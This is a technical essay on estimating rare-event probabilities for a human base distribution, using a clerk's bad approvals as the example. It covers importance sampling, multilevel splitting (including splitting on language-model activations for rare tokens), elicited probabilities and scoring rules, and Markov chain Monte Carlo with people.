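*Importance sampling squared for Bayesian inference in latent variable models* (2013) shows how much the variance of importance sampling grows when an estimated likelihood replaces the exact one. If the logarithm of the estimate's relative error is normally distributed, the variance never shrinks, and it grows exponentially with the variance of that logarithm. The share S(x) is far from meeting this assumption, because it is nearly always zero and its logarithm is then minus infinity.

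### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, such as a driver's speed, we cannot get even a useless unbiased estimate. No two recorded speeds are exactly equal, so the share of speeds equal to x is zero, and we would have to estimate a density. Rosenblatt (1956), in *Remarks on Some Nonparametric Estimates of a Density Function*, proved that no unbiased estimator of the density exists. Given n independent draws from a distribution on the real line with a continuous density, no non-negative, measurable function of the draws is right on average at every point for every such density.

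If an unbiased density estimator existed, integrating it from a to b would give an unbiased estimate of the probability that a draw lands between a and b. The order of the draws carries no information, so we can assume the estimator doesn't depend on it. The only unbiased estimate of that probability that doesn't depend on order is the share of draws between a and b, so the integral would have to equal this share for every a and b. But as b increases, the integral grows continuously, while the share jumps by 1/n each time b passes a draw. The estimator therefore cannot exist. Rosenblatt adds that the conclusion still holds if the estimator can take negative values, as long as its absolute value has a finite expected integral over some interval.

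Seheult and Quesenberry (1971) point out in *On Unbiased Estimation of Density Functions* that this holds even if the density is not continuous. They also note that several writers had found unbiased estimators for particular families of distributions, such as those related to the normal. If we assume that speeds follow a normal curve, we can get an unbiased estimate of the density at 40 metres per second, but it depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on observations of people driving at that speed.

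Biased estimates are easy to make. In one example, Rosenblatt counts the draws within a distance d of the point and divides by 2dn, where 2d is the width of the window and n is the total number of draws. With the best choice of d, halving the typical error takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times for a plain count. That is a small increase in the middle of the distribution, but the bias can be much more serious in the tail.

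Let A be speeds above 40 metres per second. Suppose one driver in a million goes that fast, and one in 100,000 drives between 39 and 40, spread evenly over that range. With d = 1, a driver recorded at 39.5 adds equally to the estimated density everywhere from 38.5 to 40.5, so a quarter of that driver's weight falls above 40. The average for all drivers between 39 and 40 is also a quarter, so they add 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the estimated probability of A. Drivers above 40 lose at most half their weight to lower speeds, so they add at least 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. An importance sampler that uses these densities will therefore converge to at least 3 × 10⁻⁶, three times the true probability, and drawing more samples from the proposal won't remove the error.

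### Splitting a rare event into common steps

There is another method for rare events that never asks for the target's density. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) dates both it and importance sampling to the 1950s. Multilevel splitting breaks the rare event into a series of steps, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. If nobody can reach A without passing through B₁ and then B₂,

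h(A) = h(B₁) · h(B₂ | B₁) · h(A | B₂).

Each factor is much larger than h(A), so a modest number of trials is enough to estimate it.

Suppose the clerk has to do three things in order to approve an unverified account: skip looking it up in the supplier register, decide against asking for a bank letter, and send the approval without a second signature. Each happens one time in a hundred, given the ones before. The company runs 10,000 trials of each step, starting each trial where the previous step left off, and sees 104, 93 and 110 lapses. Its estimate is

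0.0104 × 0.0093 × 0.0110 ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻⁶.

If the trials are independent, the relative standard error is about 17 percent. The company has used 30,000 trials in total. When it just counted, the same number gave only an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ on the rate. It would need about 90,000 trials to reach a relative standard error of 10 percent, while counting would take a hundred million replies.

The saving comes entirely from the extra trials at the later steps. If the company takes all three factors from its existing records, it divides the replies that reached B₁ by all the replies, those that reached B₂ by those that reached B₁, and those in A by those that reached B₂. Multiplying these fractions leaves the replies in A divided by all the replies, which is the plain count again.

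The extra trials are easy to get in a computer simulation. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes the usual procedure, in which particles start from the same point. Each particle that reaches a level is copied a fixed number of times, and the copies continue from there under the original process's dynamics, diverging by chance.

Copies are not quite as good as independent trials. In the clerk's case, 10,000 trials of the second step would start from about a hundred survivors of the first. Suppose one survivor in a hundred would always go on to the next step and the others never would. There is then a 37 percent chance that a hundred survivors include none that would go on, in which case the estimate is zero, even though the average rate at that step is one in a hundred.

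A step with no observed lapses also complicates the calculation. Suppose two steps each show no lapses in 10,000 trials. The rule of three limits each rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the product of the two limits is 9 × 10⁻⁸. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. If both rates were that high, the chance of observing no lapses at either step would be only 1 in 400, so a true 95 percent limit on the combined rate is about a quarter of the product.

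### What splitting asks of people

According to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015), one must in principle be able to sample from each of the conditional distributions in the product. With a simulator, this means saving its state and restarting from it. To do the same with the clerk, the company would have to recreate the situation after the first lapse, including the half-finished email, the deadline and the clerk's thoughts, and then have the clerk continue from there a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts.

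Since it can't do that, the company might give the half-finished file to other clerks. This works only if they would act as the clerk who left it would have. But people who have made one mistake are not a random sample, and treating them as one can cause an enormous error.

Suppose that 5 percent of the company's clerks are careless and skip each of the three checks one time in five, while the others never skip any. The average lapse rate for each check is then one in a hundred. If splitting picks a clerk at random for each step, it gives 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. The true rate is 0.05 × 0.2³ = 4 × 10⁻⁴, because anyone who skips the first check must be careless and so skips each later check one time in five. The company would conclude that its clerks were a hundred times safer than the imitator when they were four times more dangerous.

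It could avoid this by testing only clerks who had just skipped a check themselves. But with one trial each, only one clerk in a hundred would reach the second check, and only a fifth of those would reach the third, so the method becomes counting again. Repeating trials with the same few clerks brings back the problem of memory, because a clerk who receives the same suspicious file for the third time will probably guess that it's a test.

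Ordinary splitting also requires someone to decide where to put the levels. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive particle techniques and rare event estimation*, observe that this takes knowledge of the system that is not always available. Adaptive versions set the levels as they run, but they still need a score for how close each case has come to the rare event. Such a score could use a skipped lookup, which leaves a trace in the company's software, but a clerk's decision not to ask for a bank letter may leave no trace until the clerk has sent the reply.

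This is a serious limitation for quantilizers, because the appeal of a human base distribution was that people avoid many bad actions nobody has thought to list, and we can't lay out the steps towards an action we haven't thought of. For some actions we have thought of, such as spreading a fatal illness, no one should put volunteers one step away from doing it to see what they do.

Splitting is still useful when the steps are visible, the situations are ordinary, and the people are either interchangeable or differ in ways the company has measured. The company can also run splitting on the imitator, which it can restart from any half-written reply, but that estimates only m(A).

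### Splitting inside a language model

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark for rare tokens. They worked with the model's activations, the 512 numbers it computes just before scoring the possible next tokens, rather than searching for inputs. They measured closeness to the rare event as the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The event happens when this difference reaches zero.

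The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs. At each level it keeps the best 40 percent, copies them at random until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below the level. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, since 0.4²³ is a little under 10⁻⁹.

The random steps are meant to make the copies differ while keeping them typical of the activations above that level. The algorithm decides whether to accept a step by comparing the density of the activations before and after it. Nobody knows that density, so Parulekar and Liu fitted one to 65,536 sets of activations from ordinary inputs. They used a Student-t distribution for each coordinate, which is bell-shaped like the normal but makes extreme values more likely. The method doesn't need the density of the inputs, as importance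 sampling would, but it relies on this fitted density for the activations.

Ideal adaptive splitting gives an unbiased estimate for whatever distribution it samples from. Parulekar and Liu say that their version is unbiased except for the error caused by the mismatch between the fitted distribution and the real one. To test the effect of this mismatch, they varied the thickness of the tails on the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. They used 12 target tokens for each of three input distributions. The results below are for the hardest of the three, strings of hexadecimal characters.

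| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom (heaviest tails) | About 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (their default) | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal (thinnest tails) | 92% |

The percentages come from 12 tokens with one run each, so 8 percent is one token and 92 percent is eleven. The exact values mean little, but the trend is clear. The effect was much smaller for the other two input distributions. Replacing the separate tails for each coordinate with a joint tail removed the remaining failure at 5 degrees of freedom. Parulekar and Liu also checked whether the random steps were mixing the copies properly. They found no sign of a problem and concluded that the fitted tails more likely caused the worst underestimates.

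Error can also arise because some activations the sampler finds may not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, and have tested the method only on models with one to four layers.

Wu and Hilton could tell that a normal distribution fails so badly because they had already measured how often each token came out. The company has no such measurements for the clerk. If it fitted a distribution to the clerk's behaviour and got the tails wrong by a factor of a thousand, it could check only by counting the clerk's bad approvals, which would take decades at one in a million replies.

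## Can people state the probability of an action?

Counting the clerk's bad approvals would take decades, so the company might instead ask the clerk, or colleagues who know the clerk, to estimate the probability. Any of them can read a draft and say "one in a million". If that answer were right, it could replace h(x) in the weight. But it is a belief, and the probabilities a person assigns to actions when asked make up the belief distribution, b, which need not equal h.

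### Three questions about one draft

A researcher could ask people how likely the clerk is to send a reply, how likely other clerks are to send it, or whether sending it would be acceptable. These questions are easy to confuse because people can answer all three on a scale from 0 to 10, but only the first two answers are estimates of probability. An action can be common even if people think it is wrong, or rare even if they find it acceptable. For example, many drivers who think speeding is wrong do it every day, and hardly anyone replies to a supplier in verse, though few people would object.

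People also answer the first two questions differently. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students about a coming charity flower sale. 83 percent said they would buy at least one daffodil, and on average they expected 56 percent of other students to buy one. In the end, 43 percent did. The students' forecasts for others were closer to the truth, so the company may do better to ask a colleague than the clerk. Weights depend on ratios, and the error as a ratio is larger for the less flattering action. Only 17 percent expected to buy nothing, but more than three times as many, 57 percent, bought nothing.

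A person could be asked for the probability of one reply or of the whole set A. A correct answer for A would make importance sampling unnecessary. Computing the weights requires a probability for each draft, and people have no intuition for probabilities like 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

### Forecasts compared with behaviour

The best-known failure of such forecasts comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963. An experimenter told each participant to give another person what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. Milgram described the procedure to 14 Yale psychology students and asked how many people out of a hundred would continue to 450 volts. Their answers ranged from 0 to 3, with a mean of 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 participants (65 percent) did.

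Using the students' mean as the numerator of a weight would have made the weight 54 times too small. Critics have argued that some participants suspected the shocks were fake. If so, the students were forecasting a different action from the one these participants believed they were taking. This mismatch can arise whenever someone describes a situation in words and asks what people would do in it.

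Interventions that change people's intentions change their behaviour less. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which an intervention had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. So if the company sternly warns the clerk about fraud, the clerk's stated probability of a bad approval may fall more than the actual probability.

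All of these studies measured behaviour common enough to count among a modest number of people. To run the same comparison on an action the clerk takes once in a million replies, the company would first have to count how often it occurs across millions of replies.

### Paying for honest answers

A person may know more than they bother to say, and payment can help with that. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the stated probability and what then happens. The rule is proper if forecasters expect to earn the most by stating what they believe. The logarithmic score, for example, pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, where r is the stated probability. (Both are negative, so in practice the company would add a fixed fee.) If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected score is

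p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The slope of the expected log score with respect to the stated probability r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p. The forecaster therefore does best by stating p. But p here is the forecaster's belief, so even a perfect incentive elicits that belief, b.

The expected loss from stating r instead of p is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)],

which is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. It is very small when both probabilities are small.

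| Believed probability | Stated probability | Expected loss per question, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.020 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 0.010 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.00099 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0000067 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0059 |

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a one-in-a-million action a probability of one in a thousand has about a twentieth of the expected loss of one who says 40 percent instead of 50. If the company pays £10 per nat, the thousandfold error costs the forecaster a penny, which is too little to justify half an hour's thought. The quadratic (Brier) score, another proper rule, gives even less incentive to be accurate. Its expected loss is (r − p)², where r is the reported probability and p the true one, or about a millionth of a point for the same error.

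The company could raise the stakes, but to make the thousandfold error cost £10, it would have to pay £10,000 per nat. A forecaster who said one in a million would then lose about £138,000 if the event happened, and one who said one in a thousand would lose half that. Anyone who dislikes large losses would state a higher probability than they believed. The clerk could also cheat in a way a colleague couldn't, because the clerk controls the outcome. With £138,000 at stake, the clerk will check every account twice, so the company will no longer be measuring how the clerk normally behaves.

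Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, list this among the main difficulties of forecasting catastrophes. They warn that the data will be poor if scoring rules don't reward fine distinctions between very small probabilities. They propose scoring two teams of good forecasters on how well each predicts the other's median answer when nobody can check the event itself for decades. This gives feedback within days, but it rewards agreement with other people's beliefs, and Karger and colleagues caution that it is an imperfect proxy for accuracy. The clerk's colleagues, for example, could predict each other's beliefs about the clerk perfectly and all be wrong.

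### Betting on the next letter

Since the 1970s, people have used bets to state probabilities for human writing. Claude Shannon had earlier estimated the entropy of English by having someone guess a text letter by letter and counting the guesses. The counts show how a person ranks the letters, but not how much more likely they think the first is than the second. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. At each step the bettor divides all of their capital among 27 symbols (26 letters and the space), and the stake on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1.

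With a starting capital of 1 and a share b(xᵢ) on each correct symbol, the capital after n symbols is

C = 27ⁿ · b(x₁) · b(x₂) · … · b(xₙ).

Taking logarithms gives

average log loss = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ C bits per symbol.

Suppose a bettor bets 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of their capital on the correct letter in three successive rounds. The capital grows to 19,683 × 0.045, or about 886 times its starting value, and the loss is 4.755 − 9.791/3, or about 1.49 bits per letter. The game is equivalent to the log score, and the bettor does best on average by betting in proportion to belief.

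*Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that in Cover and King's first experiment, 12 people bet on passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, with losses from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Two people who bet on longer passages from another book had losses of 1.26 and 1.30. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) cites 1.25 as the gambling method's upper bound on the entropy. A language model's log loss is also only an upper bound.

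This is the closest anyone has come to evaluation access to a person, but the experimenter can evaluate only b. The average loss is also barely affected by bets on unlikely letters. The lecture slides *Evaluating the Human Language Model* object that bettors overestimate the probabilities of these letters. If a bettor puts a thousandth of the capital on each of 20 practically impossible letters at each step, the bettor loses 2 percent of the capital each time, which raises the loss by 0.03 bits per character. The differences between Cover and King's bettors were up to 20 times as large.

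If the company multiplies the bettor's shares together over the 200 characters of an ordinary reply, the 2 percent error compounds to 0.98²⁰⁰, which makes the result 57 times too low. For a reply of 100 characters, the result is 7.5 times too low. Because the error depends on length, the self-normalised estimator would not cancel it between short and long replies. If a bad approval contains one letter that the bettor thought practically impossible, and that letter's true probability was one in a million, the bettor's share for that letter alone is a thousand times too high.

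The betting is also exhausting. When Ren and colleagues tried to repeat it online, most people gave up before the end because they had to set odds on all 27 symbols for every character. Ren's team went back to Shannon's guessing game and collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people. With betting, a colleague at the company would have to state 5,400 numbers for one 200-character draft and 540,000 for a hundred such drafts.

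### Percentages, odds and rounding

Economists usually ask for one number per action. Early surveys of buying plans asked households whether they intended to buy a car, yes or no. The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 1990 that, even under the best conditions, such answers reveal little. If people say yes whenever their probability of buying is above one half, a no means only that the probability is below one half. F. Thomas Juster had proposed in 1966 that surveys ask for the probability, on an eleven-point scale. The lowest point on his scale was "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)". That is precise enough for car purchases, but it puts the clerk's one in a million and the imitator's one in ten thousand at the same point.

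A finer scale would not help much, because people round. Manski and Francesca Molinari found in 2010 that survey respondents mostly give multiples of 5 or 10 percent, and use single percentages mainly near 0 and 100. If a colleague rounds to the nearest percent, every probability below half a percent becomes zero, which makes the weight zero too. If the colleague rounds up to 1 percent to avoid saying "never", a true probability of one in a million becomes 10,000 times too large. Averaging over many colleagues mixes the two errors. If 990 out of 1,000 say zero and ten say 1 percent, the average is 10⁻⁴. This happens to equal the imitator's rate, but it only measures how many colleagues were unwilling to say zero.

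Marking a point on a line avoids whole numbers, but very small probabilities fall too close to the end to mark. On a line 10 centimetres long, one in a million is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from the end. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes doctors who had to state thousands of probabilities for a model of cancer of the oesophagus. They were uncomfortable with a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1, and they tended to space their marks so that they looked nice. Asking how many out of a hundred such patients would have some feature worked no better, since the disease is rare and the doctors could hardly picture a hundred cases. With lotteries, where they had to choose between betting on an event and betting on a wheel with a known chance, the doctors often found the situations too rare or too unethical to imagine.

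The format of a question can greatly change the probability people give. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of small probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

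The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. A clerk also knows more about invoices than most graduates know about extinction. But the company is trying to detect a hundredfold difference between the clerk and the imitator, and the answers to the two versions of the question differ by a factor thousands of times larger. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, describes a related instability in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. People mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but once asked to think about it, they treat it as far more likely than it is.

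People's stated beliefs can also be unreliable on familiar subjects. In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement*, Karduni, Markant and colleagues (2020) asked people how strongly pairs of things are related, such as the weight and price of diamonds. Each person answered once by drawing a line and once by making a hundred choices between two lines. For the 92 people left after the researchers removed careless answers, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 across five pairs. The correlations may be weak partly because people largely agree about diamonds, which leaves little variation to correlate, but two good measures of one stable belief should still match more closely.

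### Noise in memory

Random mistakes might seem harmless, since they should average out over many people. In the tail they don't. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people judge a probability by recalling past episodes and counting those in which the event happened. Each episode in memory carries a mark for whether it did, and with a small probability d the person misreads the mark. If the true share of episodes with the event is p, the person correctly reads a share (1 − d) of those marks and wrongly adds a share d of the rest. The expected report is

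p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

The mistakes cancel at p = 0.5, but near zero almost all of them raise the reported probability, because most episodes don't contain the event. With d = 0.01, the expected report for a one-in-a-million event is 0.01000098, or about one in a hundred.

Suppose we use such reports to calculate the weights for the clerk's two kinds of bad approval, each of which had a probability of 0.2 under the first proposal.

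| Reply | True weight | Expected weight from reports |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, with a note | 0.000004 | 0.050004 |
| Approve, no comment | 0.000001 | 0.050001 |

The estimate of h(A) converges to 0.2 × 0.050004 + 0.2 × 0.050001, or about 0.02, which is 20,000 times the true value of 10⁻⁶. The two weights are almost equal even though one reply is four times as likely as the other, so the reports contain almost no information about which bad approval is more common.

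The error grows with the number of ways to do the wrong thing. Costello and Watts show that if people judge n mutually exclusive events one at a time, the sum of their reported probabilities exceeds the probability they report that any of them happens by (n − 1)d on average, which matches a well-known bias. With a thousand ways to approve an unverified account and d = 0.01, importance sampling would give A a probability of about 10.

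The company might try to subtract the noise. It could also ask people to judge something impossible, and take the average answer as d. *Shades of Zero* (2025) used such questions for another purpose, to test whether people separate the impossible from the inconceivable by how unlikely each seems. Participants rated on a slider how likely someone is to do various things, including to "bake a cake inside a sigh". If the noise were the same for every event, as Costello and Watts assume, the average for the one-in-a-million action would be 0.98 × 10⁻⁶ higher than the average for the impossible one, and the company could solve for p.

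But each report also varies at random, with variance d(1 − d)/m, where m is the number of episodes in memory. Costello and Watts set m to 100 in one simulation. With that value and d = 0.01, a single report has a standard deviation of about 0.01. The company would need about 20 billion judgements of each event to measure the difference with a standard error of 10 percent, whereas counting took a hundred million replies.

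A better memory would reduce the noise but would not remove the 3/N limit. Under this model, p is the share of remembered episodes that contain the action, and a clerk who remembers 10,000 replies most likely remembers no bad approvals. The clerk's memory then has the same limit as any other record with no bad approvals in it.

The strongest evidence for the model comes from combinations of judgements in which the noise should cancel out. For two events, the sum of the reports for "A" and "B", minus the reports for "A and B" and "A or B", should average zero, because d is added twice and subtracted twice. In experiments, Costello and Watts found averages very close to what probability theory requires. This supports the idea that people's beliefs are more orderly than their answers suggest. It doesn't establish that d is the same for very rare events, and the fact that some people answer exactly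 zero suggests that the real pattern there is less regular.

### Correcting reports with observed frequencies

Defenders of stated probabilities can reply that consistent errors are correctable. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews evidence that judges overestimate rare events and avoid numbers close to 0 and 1, and that averages over many judges can have the same errors. If events that people give an 11 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time, we can read their 11 as 10. The company has records of many ordinary actions, such as asking for a bank letter or forwarding an email to a manager. It could collect stated probabilities for these actions, compare them with the observed frequencies, fit a correction curve and apply it to the stated probabilities of bad approvals.

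This correction should work well for ordinary actions. For rare ones, the corrected value depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data. Suppose the company finds that actions with an observed frequency of 10 percent get an average report of 10.8 percent, and actions with a frequency of 1 percent get 1.98 percent. The noise model with d = 0.01 fits both points exactly. So does a straight line between the log odds of the report and the log odds of the frequency, which is another natural choice of curve. Now suppose the average report for bad approvals is 1.0001 percent. The noise model corrects this to about one in a million, and the log-odds line corrects it to 0.4 percent, a difference of a factor of about 4,000.

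With 30,000 replies, the company could distinguish these two curves by adding a third point at a frequency of 0.1 percent, where it would expect about 30 occurrences. But other curves would pass through all three points and diverge at lower frequencies. Even if the noise model were exactly right, an error of 10⁻⁴ in d would shift the corrected probability by about the same amount, which is a hundred times the clerk's true rate.

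Practice on events with known probabilities might avoid the need for counts. Karger and colleagues recommend training forecasters on probabilities below 1 percent in simulated worlds, where the designer knows the true rate even if it is one in a million. Forecasters could learn to tell 10⁻⁴ from 10⁻⁶ and to use a scale that has room for both. This training corrects how people use small numbers, but it can't teach them how people behave. Milgram's students were mistaken about obedience, so a month of estimating lottery odds would not have changed their answer much.

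Pooling is a more promising fix. Suppose colleagues name a thousand different rare actions and give each a probability of one in a million. No single action will have a useful count, but the company should see 30 of them in total across its 30,000 replies (1,000 × 30,000 × 10⁻⁶). If it sees 300, the stated probabilities are ten times too low on average. Pooling therefore tests stated probabilities far into the tail without needing a curve.

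It tests only the average over the thousand actions, most of which are probably harmless oddities, such as signing with the wrong name. If the clerk approved unverified accounts once in 100,000 replies, ten times the stated rate, the expected total would rise only from 30 to 30.27, and there would be a 74 percent chance of finding no such approval in the records. To apply the pooled correction to bad approvals, the company has to assume that people misjudge bad approvals and oddities by the same factor. But clerks have reasons to understate how often they make bad approvals, and those reasons don't apply to the oddities.

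## Can choices between two actions reveal the probabilities?

A colleague who can't estimate a one-in-a-million probability may still be able to say which of two replies the clerk is more likely to send. If the colleague makes that choice many times, the split between the answers might reveal how many times likelier one reply is than the other. That ratio would be almost as useful as the probability itself, because the company can find the probability of a common reply by counting. Suppose the clerk asks for a bank letter about 60 percent of the time, and is 600,000 times as likely to do this as to approve an unverified account. Then the probability of approving an unverified account is h(A) = 0.6 / 600,000 = 10⁻⁶.

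Ratios are attractive because the normalising constant cancels in them, as it does in the self-normalised estimator. A full set of ratios would even supply the constant. All the probabilities add up to 1, so dividing them all by h(y) gives

1/h(y) = Σ h(x)/h(y), summed over all replies x,

and anyone who knows how every reply compares with y also knows h(y).

### Luce's rule and Barker's rule

To get from choices to ratios, we have to assume something about how people choose. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that a person with scores f(x) and f(y) for two options picks x with probability

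f(x) / [f(x) + f(y)].

If the scores are 3 and 1, the person picks the first option three times out of four, so the odds of picking it equal the ratio of the scores. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, cite several studies in which this rule fits well when people compare two stimuli on one property.

The same formula appears in physics. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each point in proportion to its probability, needs a rule for accepting or rejecting each proposed move. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) traces one such rule to Barker, who used it in 1965 for plasma calculations. If the walk is at x and the computer proposes y, Barker's rule accepts the move with probability π(y)/[π(x) + π(y)], where π is the target distribution. *A fresh take on 'Barker dynamics'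 for MCMC* (2020) gives this form for symmetric proposals, where the computer is as likely to propose y from x as x from y.

The rule works because the traffic between any two points balances. A walk that already follows π is at x with probability π(x), so it moves from x to y at a rate proportional to

π(x) · π(y) / [π(x) + π(y)].

Swapping x and y leaves this expression unchanged, so the walk moves from y to x as often as from x to y, and the distribution stays at π. Most simulations now use the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which always accepts a symmetric proposal of a more probable point. Peskun proved in 1973 that this rule gives less variable averages in the long run. But Barker's rule is identical to Luce's, so a person who chooses as Luce described can make the accept-or-reject decision in place of the computer.

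### Markov chain Monte Carlo with People

Sanborn and Griffiths (2007) described this method in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, and Sanborn and colleagues tested it in 2010 with drawings of fish. They trained participants to tell two kinds of fish apart by height. Ocean fish were equally likely to be any height, while the heights of farmed fish followed a normal distribution. Participants then saw two fish and chose the one from the farm. The computer kept the chosen fish and drew a new one of a slightly different height, and the participant chose again. Each choice was one step of the walk. After enough steps, if people follow Luce's rule, the heights of the chosen fish are a sample from the distribution the participant has in mind for farmed fish. Sanborn and colleagues report recovering the distributions they had taught, and they then used the method to study the shapes people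 associate with giraffes, horses, cats and dogs.

The company could do the same with drafts. A colleague would see two replies and pick the one they think the clerk is more likely to send. The computer would then propose a variation on the chosen reply, and the colleague would choose between the two again. Repeating this would produce a sample from the colleague's belief distribution, b. If the company instead asked which reply was better, it would get a sample of replies the colleague approves of.

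Even if the colleague's beliefs about the clerk were perfect, the method would not help with rare replies, because the walk visits bad approvals in proportion to their probability, which is once in a million steps. The method lets the company sample from b, but it can already sample from h using the clerk's records. For rare replies, the company needs the ratio between the probabilities of two particular replies, which means having people choose between the same pair many times.

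The walk also wastes human effort. In *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023) ran a related chain in which people guessed hidden friendships or paths in partly drawn networks. She points out that researchers normally discard the early answers, that successive answers are correlated, and that the number of rounds needed depends on the very distribution they are trying to find. She instead fit a parametric model to all the answers, including the early ones. This uses the data better, but the probabilities then depend partly on the chosen model.

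### When choices are too sharp or too blunt

Luce's rule requires people to choose the less likely option some of the time, in exact proportion to its score. Sanborn and colleagues note that motivated participants often favour the likelier option more than this. They allow for it with an exponent, γ:

probability of choosing x = f(x)^γ / [f(x)^γ + f(y)^γ].

With γ = 1, this is Luce's rule. As γ grows, people come closer to always choosing the higher-scoring option, and when γ is below 1, their choices are closer to coin flips than Luce's rule predicts.

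Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, derive the same formula from noise. Suppose a person's impression of each option is the logarithm of its score plus a random error, and the person picks whichever impression is higher. If the errors have a particular skewed distribution (the extreme value distribution), the probability of picking x is

1 / (1 + exp{−γ[ln f(x) − ln f(y)]}),

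which is the formula above, with 1/γ as the size of the errors. The errors can include differences between people as well as one person's lapses.

The traffic-balancing argument still works with f^γ in place of f, so the chain and the ratios both recover p^γ, where p is the distribution the researcher wanted. Using p^γ ranks the options correctly but gives the wrong relative probabilities.

| γ | A true ratio of 1 in 2 reads as | A true ratio of 1 in a million reads as |
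|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 10⁻³ |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10⁻¹² |

An exponent of 0.8 barely changes everyday comparisons but makes a one-in-a-million ratio look 16 times larger. If we raise the clerk's four probabilities from the earlier table to the power 0.8 and rescale them to sum to 1, the two bad approvals together get 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶. The answer also depends on how finely we divide the replies. If each bad approval has a thousand equally likely wordings, the same calculation gives about 6 × 10⁻⁵, although the clerk's behaviour hasn't changed.

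The company could measure γ on replies whose frequencies it knows. If one reply is a hundred times as common as another, people with γ = 1 will pick the common one 99 percent of the time, and people with γ = 0.8 only 97.5 percent. Several hundred choices would distinguish the two. The company could then raise every observed ratio to the power 1/γ.

This correction is better than any we have for stated probabilities because its only unknown is γ, which the company can measure. But it works only if γ is the same in the tail as elsewhere. If γ is 0.8 for ordinary replies and 0.7 for strange ones, a one-in-a-million ratio appears as 10⁻⁴·², which the correction turns into 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. γ may also change if people are paid more or get tired.

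### Do people follow the acceptance rules?

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, tested the Metropolis–Hastings rule, not Barker's. Twenty people played in pairs from separate rooms. Both partners sorted the same coloured patches into categories. One then proposed a name for a patch, from A to E, and the other accepted or rejected it. From each listener's own sorting, Okumura and colleagues calculated r, the probability with which the rule would accept the name. The best straight line through the actual decisions was

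probability of accepting = 0.51r + 0.48.

A listener who followed the rule exactly would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The listeners responded to r, and the rule predicted their decisions better than four simpler models. But they accepted about half of the names that the rule would almost never accept. On the easier set of colours, the fitted lines for seven of the 20 participants were at or near 100 percent acceptance for every value of r.

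A ratio inferred from these acceptances could never be much lower than 0.48, let alone as low as one in a million. The game may exaggerate the problem, though. People may accept a partner's odd name to be agreeable or to finish sooner, while a colleague comparing two drafts does not have a partner to please.

Harrison and colleagues had people choose which of two colours better matched a word such as "lavender" or "eggshell", in chains of 30 steps. When other people rated the results from 1 to 4, many of the colours matched their words poorly. Changing the size of the proposed steps, the wording of the question or the number of people per step didn't fix this. The results were much better when people used a slider to adjust one dimension of the colour at a time.

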